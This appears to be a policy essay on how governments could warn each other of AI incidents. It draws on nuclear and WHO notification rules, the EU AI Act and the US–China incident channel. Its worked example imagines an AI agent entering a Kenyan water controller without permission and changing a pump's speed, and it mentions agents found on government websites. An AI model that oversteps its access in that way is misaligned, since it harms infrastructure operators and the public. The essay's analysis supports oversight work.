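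A government can therefore have a duty to warn others before anything has escaped, which American state AI laws do not require of developers in most cases. But the convention does not specify how large a release must be. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and when the IAEA asked, no country reported an accident. A large group of scientists later argued that the most likely source was Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied it. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to endanger health, so even the source country could have argued that it had no duty to report.

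Japan notified the IAEA of the Fukushima accident in 2011, but South Korea complained that it received no warning before Japan later released contaminated water into the sea. That September, IAEA members adopted an action plan under which the agency would also analyse an emergency and explain how it might develop. Neighbouring governments need this help because most of them can't decide from a list of radiation readings whether to evacuate people.

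### What Europe and the testing institutes have

Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority that learns of a serious incident must immediately tell the European Commission. Sharing with countries outside the EU is optional. Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in those countries where necessary, but only if the two sides already have a confidentiality arrangement that protects it adequately.

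Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act covers who may hold confidential information, but sets no trigger or deadline for passing it on. If the Commission learned that a model had damaged a hospital in a country with which it had no confidentiality arrangement, it could not send that country the developer's confidential report. It could still send a short warning, because another paragraph of the article preserves the authorities' rights and duties to issue warnings across borders. The Commission should negotiate confidentiality arrangements before it needs them, because the terms take time to agree.

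National AI safety and security institutes have a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. The members run joint tests, and the British and American institutes jointly examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In late 2025 the network took a name that reflects its work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If two institutes measure models' hacking ability in the same way, one can quickly judge whether the other's alarming result is serious. But the network has no duty to report incidents, and China was not among its founders.

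### The US–China channel

The United States and China, which have the most capable models, have taken the longest to start talking. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes their first attempt, in Switzerland in 2024. According to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

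On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met a Chinese team led by the vice-premier, He Lifeng, and proposed that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls, which had derailed the meeting in Switzerland, out of the talks. Later that week President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

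It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Bessent later said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The dialogue was a separate meeting, which both governments had confirmed for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public account of it seems to have appeared by the end of the month.

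The September announcement left much for the planned talks to settle. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Wallstreetcn's Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists more basic questions: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information it must report them, and what happens if it does not. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

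The choice of negotiators could also matter. China's commerce ministry called the September meeting the first AI dialogue and placed it within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. In October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the next meeting would be, and its spokeswoman referred him to the department responsible. Trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention, but a trade dispute could end the dialogue. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that the current truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An emergency line should have its own technical staff who answer even when trade talks are going badly.

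### Which incidents should call for an international response

Officials and researchers have suggested quite different triggers for a warning. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views, some of which are predictions of what the governments will agree on.

| Source | Trigger | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | An AI incident that threatens national security | Each government decides for itself what qualifies |
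| Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy | An agent gets into computer systems in either country without permission | Misses stolen model weights and help with weapons |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts a hospital | The warning comes after the harm |
| Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution | Effects on nuclear command systems or similar infrastructure, for rapid contact between leaders | Too high a threshold for ordinary warnings |
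| Gomez and Machado | Help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights or loss of control, at once; other events after assessment | Needs evidence that several parties hold separately |

Triolo's trigger is the best one to start with, because it is as easy to apply between governments as in a domestic reporting law. He adds that each government first needs a rule requiring its own companies to report. The United States has no such federal rule, so the US government may be promising China warnings that it has no right to receive from OpenAI or Anthropic.

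In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado build on the criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested and suggest a method for writing triggers. Whoever writes the trigger takes one type of incident, traces it from the first sign to the final harm, and marks who can observe each stage and when. This shows in advance which triggers would depend on facts that the person applying them can't see.

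### Four health questions and one AI incident

Suppose the model in the opening example is now on sale. A Californian company developed it, and a shipping firm runs it as an agent in a data centre in Singapore. One night the agent gets into a controller at a water company in Kenya and changes a pump's speed. An operator notices and reverses the change within an hour, and nobody is hurt. The table applies the WHO's four questions to what people know the next day.

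| Question | Who has the evidence | Answer the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Is the effect serious? | The water company | No actual harm; no agreed scale for what could have happened |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | The developer, for its own model | Yes, though no one has figures for all developers |
| Could it spread to other countries? | The developer, the maker of the controller and the security agency | Unknown unless all three contribute |
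| Could it lead to restrictions on trade? | Trade and security officials | Possibly, but there are few precedents |

Kenyan officials can firmly answer yes to only one question, and notification requires two. If the American security agency disclosed that water companies in several countries use the same flawed controller, the officials could also answer yes to the question about the risk of spread. The agency wouldn't need to reveal its source to disclose this.

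Officials will also find it harder to answer yes to the second question. Health officials know roughly how much influenza to expect in January, so they can recognise an abnormal outbreak. Nobody has comparable figures for agents that enter other people's equipment. If intrusions become common, an official could truthfully say that the next one is not unusual. The WHO avoids this problem for the diseases on its short list, such as smallpox, by making every case reportable. Unauthorised entry into industrial equipment could have the same status.

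It is also unclear which country should give the warning. The harm occurred in Kenya, the agent ran in Singapore and the developer is in the United States. Under the health regulations, the country where the event happened normally has to report it, but other countries must also report certain evidence of a danger abroad within 24 hours. For AI, all three governments should report what they know. An organization would then need to combine the reports, as the WHO and the IAEA do. The US–China channel has no such organization, and it would not reach Kenya.

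### Why governments stay silent

Trade and travel restrictions are the most predictable harm to a country that reports a danger honestly. During the Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of the WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures it had not recommended. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries restricted flights from southern Africa within days. The International Health Regulations require a government that seriously disrupts travel or trade to send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can ask the government to reconsider but can't force it to. A country that admits to an accident with an AI model might similarly find its companies' models banned abroad. Governments could at least promise that any ban following a prompt report would cover only the model concerned and end on a fixed date unless they gave reasons for renewing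 it.

Embarrassment is less of a reason to stay silent when an event will become public anyway. The Soviet Union could not hide the radioactive cloud from Chernobyl once it set off alarms in Sweden, and the WHO can question a government about news reports. AI incidents leave weaker evidence abroad. Transluce found traces of AI agents on government websites but could not attribute all of them, so a government that stays silent has a better chance of avoiding blame. Shared records of intrusions would make silence riskier. A government could contribute the time, the method and the type of system without naming the victim.

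A government can usually warn another without exposing its intelligence sources, because the recipient mostly needs to know what to disconnect. The nuclear convention requires states to report a release and its likely path, but not the reactor's design, and lets them provide information in confidence. It does not require them to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would do so voluntarily. An AI agreement would probably need a similar exception for military models, which would exempt some of the most dangerous incidents from reporting.

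Rivals also fear giving away an advantage. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes former American officials who value AI talks with China for what they reveal about its progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read those remarks too, and Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that they see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". A first alert should therefore omit any information about how a model works and any unrepaired flaw that the recipient could exploit elsewhere.

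Staying silent is also risky, because the other side may mistake an accident for an attack. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Christopher LaRoche asking how either government could assure the other that agents in its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. Giving a warning before the other side finds the agents would help. To use invented figures, suppose Beijing thinks an American agent found in its power grid is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. It expects Washington to warn it before the discovery in 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, since an attacker rarely exposes its own operation. An early warning lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to about 8% (0.05 ÷ 0.65). If Beijing finds the agent first, the probability rises to about 70% (0.95 ÷ 1.35), and a later call saying that it was an accident may do little to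 reduce it, because an attacker would say the same.

Passing warnings to Beijing works only if Beijing expects them to be honest, so the two sides need some practice giving them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* for regular talks before the first emergency. Exchanging minor alerts and running monthly drills would show each government how the other behaves when the stakes are low.
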